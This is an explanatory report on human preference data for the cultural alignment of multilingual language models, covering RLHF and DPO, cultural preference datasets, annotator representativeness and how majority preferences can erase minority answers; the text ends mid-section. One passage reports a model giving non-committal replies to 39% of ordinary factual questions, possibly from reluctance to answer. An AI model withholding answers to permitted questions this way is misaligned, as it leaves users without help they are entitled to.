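# Human Preference Data for the Cultural Alignment of Multilingual Language Models

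## How does a language model learn from human preferences about culture?

Human preference data are records of which answers people preferred when shown several answers to the same question. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use these records late in training to make the models' answers more like the ones people preferred. Most of the records are general preference data, which concern helpfulness, honesty or safety, and a small part concerns culture.

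*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, with answers rated by people from each culture. One example in its annotation guidelines is the question of why a guest in China should never stand chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. One answer is that mourners set out rice this way at funerals and gravesides, so the gesture brings bad luck. Another is that the gesture insults the cook by showing dislike of the food. Both answers are grammatical and sound reasonable to an outsider, but someone who grew up in China would accept the first and reject the second. A rating or choice of this kind, made by someone who grew up in the culture concerned, is a native judgment. The question, its two answers and a mark on the better one make a preference pair.

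### From reading text to comparing answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Most of a model's information about a culture comes from this text, which puts some cultures at a disadvantage because locals seldom write down what everybody around them knows.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model still predicts the next token, but the text now consists of example questions with suitable answers, and the model learns to imitate those answers. For the chopsticks question, it would be trained to produce the funeral answer. The data doesn't mark the insulted-cook answer as wrong, because that answer never appears in it.

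Preference tuning supplies the missing contrast by training the model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. It is also practical because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and people choose between them. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, on these preference pairs so that it can score answers in place of a person. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

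To turn choices into scores, most methods rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer (w for "winning") and $y_l$ the rejected one (l for "losing"). The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The function $r$ is the reward, a hidden score for how good an answer is. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance.

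The formula assumes that everyone's choices reflect the same score for each answer. That assumption is harmless when annotators judge whether a sum is correct, but less so when they judge manners. If half the annotators come from a place where one answer is right and half from a place where the other is, the best-fitting scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the pair.

### The DPO loss, with one pair worked through

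A separate reward model is a weak point. *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 textbook, warns that reward modelling is hard in itself, and that a badly trained reward model can spoil everything the language model learns from it.

 Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without one.

The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the model as it stood before preference tuning. The penalty on drift matters because a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on. For any reward function $r$, the model that best meets this goal has a known form:

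$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, the ideal model $\pi^*$ takes the probability that the earlier model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gave to each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

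Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small, which developers can compute straight from a preference pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \quad \text{where } h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

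The symbols $x$, $y_w$, $y_l$ and $\sigma$ mean the same as above, and the logarithms are natural. The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy, usually of the model after SFT. The log-ratio $h(y)$ is positive if training has made answer $y$ more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Training averages the loss over all pairs.

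Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the funeral answer and −1 for the insulted-cook answer. The model then gives the funeral answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gave it, and the insulted-cook answer about 0.37 times. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Guo and colleagues used, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The logistic function of 0.3 is 0.574, and the negative logarithm of 0.574 is about 0.554, which is the loss. Before training, both log-ratios and the margin were zero, so the loss was 0.693. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would rise to 0.854.

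Pairs that the model orders wrongly also have a larger effect on its parameters. The update formula gives each pair a weight, which is 0.5 at the start of training. The weight falls to 0.43 for the pair above and would rise to 0.57 if the order were reversed.

DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference model, so the loss can fall while the wrong answer remains more likely. Suppose the two answers are equally long, and the reference model gave the funeral answer a log-probability of −60 and the insulted-cook answer −40. If the same tuning brings them to −58 and −41, the model is still more likely to give the insulted-cook answer. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that after DPO, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. The problem is probably worst when the pretraining text contained little about a culture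 and the reference model gave the local answer a much lower probability.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) later introduced KTO, which needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable, rather than pairs of answers. DPO compares an answer's log-ratio with that of a rival answer, whereas KTO compares it with an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model.

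SimPO drops the reference model and scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, which is close to the quantity that guides generation. It also subtracts a fixed target margin from the difference between the two scores, so the loss is still sizeable when the preferred answer scores only slightly higher.

### Fluency, cultural awareness and values

All of these methods use whatever judgments they are given, so what a model learns depends on what the judgments are about. Discussions of "cultural alignment" often conflate three things. Fluency is the ability to read and write a language correctly and idiomatically. Cultural awareness is how well a model understands and answers questions about a culture's entities, norms, everyday knowledge, opinions and language. Value alignment with a population is how closely a model's stated opinions match those the population gives in surveys.

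Fluency is the easiest to see and so the easiest to mistake for the others. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this mistake an "illusion of cultural alignment" in *MSQA*. They tested 21 models on 1,064 factual questions that native speakers had drawn from local sources in 11 language groups. Some of the researchers who worked on the test were from ByteDance, whose model Doubao-2.0-Pro-H scored 55.7 out of 100 on the Chinese questions, against 44.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the Korean questions, Doubao scored 34.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 62.4. Differences in what each model's training data contained about the two countries can explain this reversal more easily than general skill with languages can.

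On the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French and 11.3 in Chinese. Some of that gap may reflect reluctance to answer, because across all languages the model gave a non-committal reply 39% of the time and had the lowest share of wrong answers of any model. Chen and colleagues also treat knowledge of local facts as necessary but not sufficient for cultural competence, since a model may have the right fact and apply it badly.

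Value alignment has to be measured differently. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) took topics from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and recorded the share of each population in favour. They then asked models, in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, to imagine random people's replies on the same topics, and calculated the share of those replies in favour. The more closely the two sets of shares tracked each other, the better the alignment. In Google's Gemma models, alignment rose with ability in the language. In OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024, alignment did not rise with ability in languages other than English. Two model families are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that better language skills don't necessarily make a model's answers match a population's opinions.

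A model that expresses a culture's values does not necessarily behave in ways that fit that culture. Knowing that respect for elders matters, for example, is not enough to know how to greet an uncle. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) gives the example of a model that endorses strong hierarchy in an abstract questionnaire and then writes a blunt workplace email. In a related result from *The Culture Within* (2026), a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model gave culturally fitting open-ended answers in 64.3%, 60.8% and 75.1% of cases when given only the value at stake in a situation, and in 62.9%, 69.4% and 77.4% when given only the name of the country.

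Preference pairs can carry several kinds of information at once, which makes them appealing but also hard to interpret. An annotator who picks one answer over another may share its values, or may find it more accurate, more fluent or better laid out. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that researchers who want to know a community's values should ask people to state their priorities directly. The problem is less serious for preference data meant to improve cultural awareness, because annotators are then supposed to judge answers largely on accuracy.

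### Five kinds of cultural question

Cultural awareness covers several kinds of knowledge, and Guo and colleagues sort their questions into five categories. The examples below come from their material on China.

| Category | What the question asks about | Example | An answer locals would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | A fact about something specific to the culture | Where does the rice wine Jiafanjiu come from? | Zhejiang province |
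| Opinion | How people see something in the culture | Do Chinese people like stinky tofu? | Some do; many do not |
| Social norms | Accepted behaviour between people | May one call older people by their first names? | Usually not; a title or a family term such as "aunt" is polite |
| Commonsense | Everyday facts that locals take for granted | Should one bring toilet paper to public toilets? | Often yes, especially to older ones |
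| Literacy | Proverbs, slang and literature | What does 不管三七二十一 ("never mind that three sevens are twenty-one") mean? | Regardless of anything |

The distinction between norms and commonsense is the least obvious. The guidelines base it on how people acquire the knowledge. Children learn norms deliberately, such as how to address an elder, but people pick up commonsense, such as knowledge about toilet paper, without trying to learn it. The guidelines also exclude questions that merely mention a country, such as one about China's population.

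Locals know more about some categories than others. When Guo and colleagues asked native speakers which questions they could answer without looking anything up, the Japanese participants knew 93% of the commonsense answers and 17% of those about entities. Growing up in a place therefore mostly qualifies someone to judge answers about commonsense and norms, but a native judge often also needs a reference work for entities and literacy.

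### Four choices behind any source of preference data

Four choices define a source of preference data: who writes the question, who writes the candidate answers (the set an annotator chooses from), who judges them, and in what language. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, by Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), shows how much each choice can matter. It describes ArabPref, a set of preference pairs about behaviour in the 22 countries of the Arab League.

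Whoever writes the questions decides which parts of a culture come up. Liang and colleagues drew their topics from travel blogs, embassies' travel advice and CultureBank, a collection of cultural descriptions. Such sources are useful for learning what surprises visitors, but they are likely to have less detail on matters that arise only among locals, such as how two families agree on who pays for a wedding.

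The candidate answers limit what a model can learn from a preference judgment. For ArabPref, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote both the preferred and the discouraged behaviour in each pair from the collected sources. In CARE, annotators rated answers from nine models, and the highest- and lowest-rated answers to a question became its pair. As Yao and colleagues observe, a preference identifies only the favoured answer among those offered. If every candidate makes the mistake of explaining the chopsticks as an insult to the cook, the best-phrased version of that mistake becomes the preferred answer.

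The judge may be a native of the culture, an outsider or another model. Preference data is synthetic when a model produces the answers, the labels or both, and no person judges each pair. Native annotators reviewed ArabPref's test pairs and rejected about 15% of the English candidates, which gives a rough idea of how many bad pairs remain when nobody checks. Where the native annotators come from also matters. ArabPref lists holding hands in public as something couples should avoid in Egypt and Syria, but as acceptable in Lebanon. An "Arab" annotator could mark the same answer right or wrong depending on where they grew up.

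Language is often the last thing these projects address. Liang and colleagues prepared their pairs in English and then translated them into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language that Arab countries share, and native speakers checked the test translations. CARE's questions are in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, though annotators translated some of them from English collections. ArabPref does not yet cover the regional dialects, which someone in Tunis or Muscat would be more likely to use when asking a friend such a question.

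## What human preference data exist, and how little of it concerns culture?

Few datasets were designed with culture in mind in all four of these respects. Since 2022, companies, universities and volunteers have released well over half a million human judgments of model answers, but most come from general-purpose collections, and several of those are only in English. CARE, in which native speakers judged answers about their own cultures, has fewer than 3,000 preference pairs for training.

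### The open datasets

Anthropic released HH-RLHF, one of the first general preference datasets, in April 2022. It is entirely in English. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider it low-quality by current standards, partly because its prompts were simple and weak models wrote the answers. Only two of the nine general datasets they compare, their own and OpenAssistant, are multilingual.

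*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, collected from more than 13,500 volunteers. The conversations are the general kind that people have with a chatbot.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA released a dataset of 40,476 comparisons, of which 8,063 are in 13 languages other than English. The multilingual prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT from before April 2023. Each language has roughly the share it had in ShareGPT, so Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual part and Indonesian 2%, or about 170 comparisons. Arabic and Hindi are absent. Annotators had to be fluent in the language they judged and had to mark down answers in the wrong language. Fluency is a weaker requirement than growing up in a culture, since a fluent speaker of Spanish may have learned it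 in Madrid, Lima or a classroom.

*IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) covers only Indonesian. Five models each answered 522 Indonesian prompts, and 17 native speakers rated the answers for relevance and fluency, which yielded 4,099 preference pairs. The annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. But the prompts include mathematics, logic, coding and translation, and neither rating measures whether an answer suits Indonesian culture. Eleven of the 17 annotators were students, and nine studied or worked in information technology. Wiyono and colleagues acknowledge that such a narrow group may not represent Indonesians in general.

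A newer source is compar:IA, an "arena" run by the French government where members of the public compare models' answers and vote. *compar:IA* (2026) describes its data as mostly French. The project plans to add European languages that have little evaluation data, and aims to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes for each. Later versions may include optional questions about users' backgrounds. Without this information, researchers can't separate the votes of people who grew up in France from those of French speakers elsewhere.

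Other projects select judges for their knowledge. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses to test a training method, has 10,461 comparisons with four judgments each, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant subject. For a question about wedding customs, the equivalent expert would be someone who grew up with those customs.

Three datasets, PRISM, Community Alignment and CARE, focus more on values or culture. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to discuss values and controversies with chatbots and rate the answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) introduced Community Alignment in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* to record differences in values. It has 233,319 comparisons from five countries.

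| Dataset | Year | Human judgments | Annotators | Where annotators come from | Languages | Cultural focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | – | Crowdworkers | – | English | None |
| OpenAssistant | 2023 | 461,292 ratings | 13,500+ volunteers | Worldwide | 35 | None |
| PRISM | 2024 | 68,371 rated answers to 27,172 messages | 1,500 | 75 countries of birth | 99% English | Values and controversies |
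| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 comparisons | 6,400+ | About 75 countries and regions | English and 13 others | None |
| IndoPref | 2025 | 4,099 pairs | 17 | Indonesia | Indonesian | Local prompts, but ratings of relevance and fluency |
| CARE | 2025 | 31,700 rated answers to 3,490 questions | 9 | China, Japan and the Arab world | Chinese, Arabic, Japanese | All questions |
| Community Alignment | 2026 | 233,319 comparisons | About 3,500 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Several | Differences in values |
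| compar:IA | 2026 | – | Members of the public | – | Mostly French | None |

The counts are not directly comparable because Guo and colleagues, in their experiments, turn nine rated answers to one CARE question into a single preference pair, whereas each HelpSteer3 comparison is already a pair. The table also omits two cultural datasets from 2026 whose training pairs are synthetic. One is ArabPref, and the other, from *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), contains roughly 500,000 pairs generated from survey responses.

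### How much of the general data is about culture?

A general dataset may still contain cultural questions, because people ask chatbots about festivals and food as well as code. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many. They used Command A, a model from their company, Cohere, to label 5.6 million examples from datasets used at different stages of training. For the later stages they labelled only the prompts, assuming that any adequate answer to a cultural prompt also has cultural content.

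The model labelled 65% of a multilingual pretraining collection as cultural, against 12% of a supervised fine-tuning set and 0.8% of a reasoning training set. It labelled 18% of UltraFeedback as cultural, a widely used preference dataset whose preference labels come from GPT-4 rather than people. Subject matter explains much of the difference. Mathematics made up about two fifths of the fine-tuning set, and few mathematics problems involve culture. Within UltraFeedback, the cultural share ranged from under 1% of coding prompts to 36% of humanities and arts prompts.

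Sahu and colleagues classified 24% of the prompts in ShareLM, a collection of users' conversations with AI models, as cultural. They did not label HelpSteer3 or OpenAssistant. HelpSteer3's prompts also come from users' conversations, so its cultural share may be similar, although more than a third of its comparisons belong to separate sections on code and science.

These percentages probably overstate how often a native judgment would help. The labels include a broad "general culture" category for food, holidays, names and translation, and one example is a request to translate a line about a knight and a king into Brazilian Portuguese. A translator could do that without knowing about life in Brazil. People also disagree about what counts as culture. When three annotators labelled a sample by hand, their agreement on the culture label (alpha) ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean.

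A stricter count gives much lower figures. The Aya dataset consists of questions and answers that volunteers around the world wrote in their own languages, and Sahu and colleagues' model labelled 68% of its prompts as cultural. Guo and colleagues went through the Chinese, Japanese and Arabic questions by hand and discarded any that weren't specific to a culture, such as how many hearts an octopus has. They kept 27% of the Chinese questions, 18% of the Japanese and 3% of the Arabic. Part of the gap comes from the choice of languages, since the 68% covers all of Aya. The hand count is the better guide for preference tuning on culture, because native speakers have no special authority on general questions.

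PRISM's share was 50%, which is high for a preference dataset, because Kirk and colleagues told participants to raise personal values and controversial subjects. One prompt that counted as cultural came from someone who regretted Brexit and asked for the model's opinion. Such a prompt reveals a lot about a person's politics, but answering it well takes little of the everyday knowledge that CARE covers.

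### How PRISM recorded who was judging

PRISM's main advantage is that it links each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. Kirk and colleagues recruited participants in November and December 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants had to be fluent in English. They earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average.

Prolific could supply samples that matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender only for the United Kingdom and the United States, with a minimum of 300 people each. For other places, the team set up 33 national studies in countries with more than one eligible worker. They set quotas to give each region of the world a similar number of participants and balanced men and women where they could.

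Before talking to any model, participants filled in a survey that asked for their age, gender, education, employment, marital status, religion, ethnicity, level of English, country of birth and country of residence. The last two are especially useful for cultural research, because someone born in Nigeria who lives in London may judge an answer about Nigerian manners differently from someone born in London. Participants also described their values, wrote instructions for an ideal AI model and rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy.

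Participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, since no fixed list suits every country. They gave 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion. The researchers first had GPT-4 Turbo sort these into groups, but it classified people who had written only "american" as white. Two of them then checked the labels by hand.

Each participant then held six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something that people in their community, culture or country would disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidance on what makes an answer good. After a conversation about what to cook for dinner, one participant suggested the model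 should have mentioned different food traditions, adding, "Not everything is US based."

The sample is still far from representative of the world. About 65% of participants described themselves as white and half as non-religious, and 31 of the 1,500 were Muslim. Of the participants from the Middle East, 94% were from Israel. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the United States and Britain together supplied more than 40% of participants because of the two census-matched samples. Researchers can remove or shrink those samples, but doing so does not add participants from countries that have few.

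PRISM also records opinions more than local knowledge. A participant might give an answer about abortion a low score because it misstates their country's law, because they disagree with it, or because the model refused to take a side. These data are useful for studying what different people want from a chatbot, but less useful for teaching a model how to address an uncle, since participants would have had to think of raising that subject themselves.

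### How Guo and colleagues built CARE

Guo and colleagues first looked for existing cultural questions. Aya had yielded so little in Arabic that they also searched about 2,000 items from CIDAR, a set of Arabic instructions and answers. They took more questions from four English collections of cultural knowledge, CultureBank, CulturalBench, GeoMLAMA and FORK, which covered many regions but had little on each. Much of this material was multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank. The team translated the questions by hand, rewrote the answers as ordinary prose, added explanations, and toned down stereotypes and overgeneralisations.

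| Source of questions | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 1,324 of 4,909 | 457 of 14,210 | 600 of 3,264 |
| CIDAR | – | 162 of about 2,000 | – |
| Four English collections | 60 | 61 | 50 |
| New questions | 190 | 196 | 260 |
| Total | 1,574 | 876 | 910 |

These counts add up to 3,360, slightly fewer than the 3,490 questions that Guo and colleagues give as the total.

Sorting the questions into CARE's five categories showed that the six existing sources had very little on norms and commonsense. CARE has 16.6 times as many questions in these two categories as the six sources combined. If all 646 new questions belong to the two categories, the existing sources supplied only about 40 questions on norms and commonsense.

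To fill the gap, the researchers turned to people who had moved abroad. Native speakers searched social media, including Reddit, Twitter and the Chinese sites Zhihu and RedNote, for phrases such as "culture shock" and "most surprised abroad". They then wrote questions based on what they found and their own experience. The method helps uncover common sense that locals leave unsaid. Someone who has only lived in China may never wonder whether a cinema ticket shows when the film starts or when the trailers do, but the question comes up quickly after a move to a country that does it differently.

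The same method probably misses customs that are alike at home and abroad, since these surprise nobody. It also favours what people notice when they study or work in another country, such as shops, transport and dealings with strangers. Customs that arise mainly within families or later in life may be harder to find this way.

Nine models then wrote answers to the questions. Five were large (GPT-4o, Mistral-Large, Llama3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma2-27B) and four were smaller relatives of these. Native annotators ranked the answers by how well they suited the culture and scored each from 1 to 10. Nine answers to each of the 3,490 questions would make 31,410, and answers written by people presumably account for the rest of the 31,700 in the dataset.

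As with the chopsticks question, an outsider may not notice a wrong answer. Models often describe *laowai*, a Chinese word for foreigners, as disrespectful, although it is usually neutral. To a reader who doesn't speak Chinese, a warning against the word might look like the more careful and culturally sensitive answer.

Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators selected the questions and rated the answers. The Chinese and Arab annotators were university students paid $18 an hour, and the Japanese annotators were workers with degrees and experience of living abroad. To check the ratings, Guo and colleagues recruited nine more people (four Chinese, one Arab and four Japanese), who each rated the answers to 75 questions, 15 from each category. Krippendorff's alpha between the new ratings and the original ones was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arabic and 0.92 for Japanese.

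The researchers excluded highly sensitive and controversial questions, such as "Are security concerns about the niqab exaggerated or justified?" They kept opinion questions on which a neutral answer could satisfy most people, such as whether the Chinese like stinky tofu. PRISM did almost the reverse and required participants to look for disagreement. Leaving out controversial questions makes the ratings easier to reproduce, as Guo and colleagues say, but it must also have raised the agreement figures.

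CARE sets aside 150 questions per culture for testing and keeps 2,914 for training. With one pair per question, it provides at most 2,914 training pairs, while HelpSteer3 has about 14 times as many comparisons. The CARE training questions are divided by language: 1,513 in Chinese, 757 in Japanese and 644 in Arabic. Some of them concern other countries, such as Germany or the United States. The shortage is greatest in norms and commonsense, where 180 questions are used for testing and roughly 500 remain for training across all three cultures.

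### What can nine annotators represent?

The number of annotators needed depends on how widely people in a culture share the knowledge being tested. If 95% of people in a country know that standing chopsticks upright in rice recalls a funeral, two people chosen at random will both know it about 90% of the time, so a third or fourth annotator would add little.

A small group of annotators can miss customs that vary within a country. Suppose that 70% of people follow one custom at weddings and 30% follow another. Two annotators chosen at random will both belong to the majority 49% of the time, and they may then treat the minority's custom as a mistake. With five annotators, the chance that all belong to the majority falls to 17%. Real annotators are not a random sample, however. CARE's are educated and have experience of life abroad, so they may share habits that are less common among older,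 less educated or rural people.

The problem is most serious for Arabic. Two people rated all the Arabic answers, and they can have grown up in at most a few of the 22 Arab League countries. Customs differ between these countries, for example on holding hands in public. For ArabPref, Liang and colleagues instead used 40 reviewers, two or three for each country, and 95% of them lived in their home country.

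Guo and colleagues reply that their annotators searched online platforms for material and so captured knowledge from a wider community than their own. This is a good defence of the questions but a weaker one of the ratings, because the same few people still decided which answers were right.

High agreement doesn't show that the judgments are right, because two students from the same city could agree on every answer and both be wrong about the rest of the country. In the Arabic check, the alpha of 0.86 is based on one additional person and 75 questions. Many of the judgments may also have been easy, because the nine models differed so much in ability. When GPT-4o later graded answers to CARE's Arabic test questions, it gave its own an average of 8.1 out of 10 and Mistral-7B's 2.1. A native speaker could often distinguish between answers of such different quality without considering the details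 of local custom.

CARE's preference pairs use only the best and worst answers, so small differences between annotators, such as a 6 versus a 7, matter little. The ratings are therefore probably most reliable for obvious errors about widely shared knowledge, and least reliable where the answer varies by region, class or age.

### Why are such data scarce?

Kilcher and colleagues write that good human feedback is hard to come by because it is expensive to create and often remains proprietary.

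Annotators' pay is only part of the expense. PRISM's participants would have earned roughly £15,000 in total at £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, or 22 pence for each answer they rated. CARE's 31,700 ratings may have cost less. If each took a minute, they would have taken about 530 hours and cost around $9,500 at $18 an hour. A university can afford these sums, but researchers must also obtain ethics approval, build an interface, process the data and check much of it by hand. Kirk and colleagues say that this work cannot keep up with the pace at which companies release models, and that the expense and inconvenience make it tempting to simulate people's responses with a model.

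The results also become outdated as models improve, because new models may no longer make the mistakes found in the rejected answers. Wang and colleagues criticise HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant partly for this reason, two or three years after their release. CARE's answers come from models that were current in 2024. Its questions should stay useful longer, but someone would have to pay native speakers to rate new answers.

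Recruitment is harder in some countries than others. Kirk and colleagues found that Prolific's workers outside the United States and Britain were concentrated in Europe and North America. The problem persisted in 2026, when Agarwal and colleagues found enough people on Prolific to judge their models in India, Brazil and Japan, but too few in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and had to do without human judgments there. Crowdworkers also need internet access and some interest in online tasks, so anyone studying the customs of farmers or the elderly would probably have to find participants another way, as the large social surveys do by sending trained interviewers to visit people in person.

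Licences restrict the use of some released data. Wang and colleagues say that OpenAI's terms can limit the commercial use of datasets with labels from GPT-4, and they kept ChatGPT's answers out of their own dataset. PRISM's licences allow commercial use of participants' words but not of the models' answers, and a company would need both to train a product on PRISM's preference pairs.

Much other human feedback never becomes public. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data, even though they had the strongest models. Some of that private data may well concern culture, but outside researchers cannot check what it covers or build on it.

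Companies that publish a dataset can describe its annotators in detail. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, report that the annotators of Community Alignment come from five countries and are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. NVIDIA lists the locations of HelpSteer3's annotators by country for each part of the dataset. In the general part, 57% were in the United States, 17% in Britain and 11% in Canada. Annotators of the multilingual part were more dispersed, with 13% in mainland China, 7% in South Korea and 6% in Taiwan. NVIDIA gives the total as 77 countries and regions, though its list includes Britain and Greece twice. The list doesn't show where annotators grew up, so it can't establish how many of their choices were native judgments. These descriptions also may not apply to the private data that companies use for their own products.

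NVIDIA's list also suggests that a shortage of annotators is not always the obstacle. Scale AI, the contractor, found about 24% of the annotators who judged code in Arab countries, mostly Egypt, and another 20% in India, but HelpSteer3 has no comparisons in Arabic or Hindi.

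## What does preference tuning do to cultures missing from its data?

A culture can be missing from preference data in two ways. Its members may be so few among the annotators that others outvote them, in which case preference tuning can remove the minority's answer almost entirely. Or the questions that matter to them may never come up, in which case the model's answers to those questions depend mostly on its earlier training.

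### How a 90% majority becomes a near-certainty

Suppose 100 people compare two answers to the question of whether a dinner guest should finish everything on the plate. Answer A says to finish the food, and answer B says to leave some. Ninety people prefer A because they grew up where a clean plate is a compliment to the cook. The other ten prefer B because they grew up where an empty plate suggests that the host served too little, and each group is right about its own culture.

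The usual practice, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out formally, is to pool everyone's choices and fit a single reward to them. The best fit makes the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring A equal to the share of people who chose it:

$$\sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = 0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

The reward model would learn the same gap if all 100 people shared one culture and each chose A nine times out of ten. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that researchers cannot distinguish these situations using comparisons between two answers and need rankings of three or more.

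Tuning then turns the gap into behaviour. Under the formula for the ideal model given earlier, the odds of A against B are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(\ln 9)/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times 9^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is again the weight of the penalty on drift, known as the KL penalty. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the odds are 9 to 1. The tuned model gives A 90% of the time, just as the annotators did. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds are $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to 1. Answer B disappears, although the annotators only said which answer they preferred and nobody said that B was wrong.

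The table shows how often the tuned model gives answer A, assuming that A and B are the only possible answers.

| Penalty weight β | Reference model gives A 25% of the time | Reference model gives A 50% of the time | Reference model gives A 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 1 | 75% | 90% | 96.4% |
| 0.5 | 96.4% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

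If the penalty for departing from the original model is strong, the result still depends heavily on what the model learned before preference tuning, but if it is weak, the model ends up favoring the majority's preferences almost regardless of its starting point. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences are virtually ignored.

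DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss has the same optimum as tuning with one, so the odds are the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO makes the reward implicit and still has no theory of whose preferences count.

Real training differs from this calculation in two ways. Developers usually stop long before the model reaches such odds. In the chopsticks example, the two log-ratios differed by 3, but odds of 3.5 billion to 1 would need a difference of about 22. But many pairs record only one person's choice. If only one of the 100 annotators judges the plate question, there is a 90% chance that the dataset records A as better, without showing that anyone disagreed. The loss then keeps falling however wide the gap becomes.

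Naming a country in the question would remove the conflict, because the two groups would no longer be voting on the same prompt, but someone from the smaller culture would still have to judge the answers about that culture.

### A test with majorities of known size

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran an experiment similar to this example, but with groups of Americans instead of cultures. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed, including 200 that divided people by political party. They built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

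They trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on these sets, using SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to each prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards.

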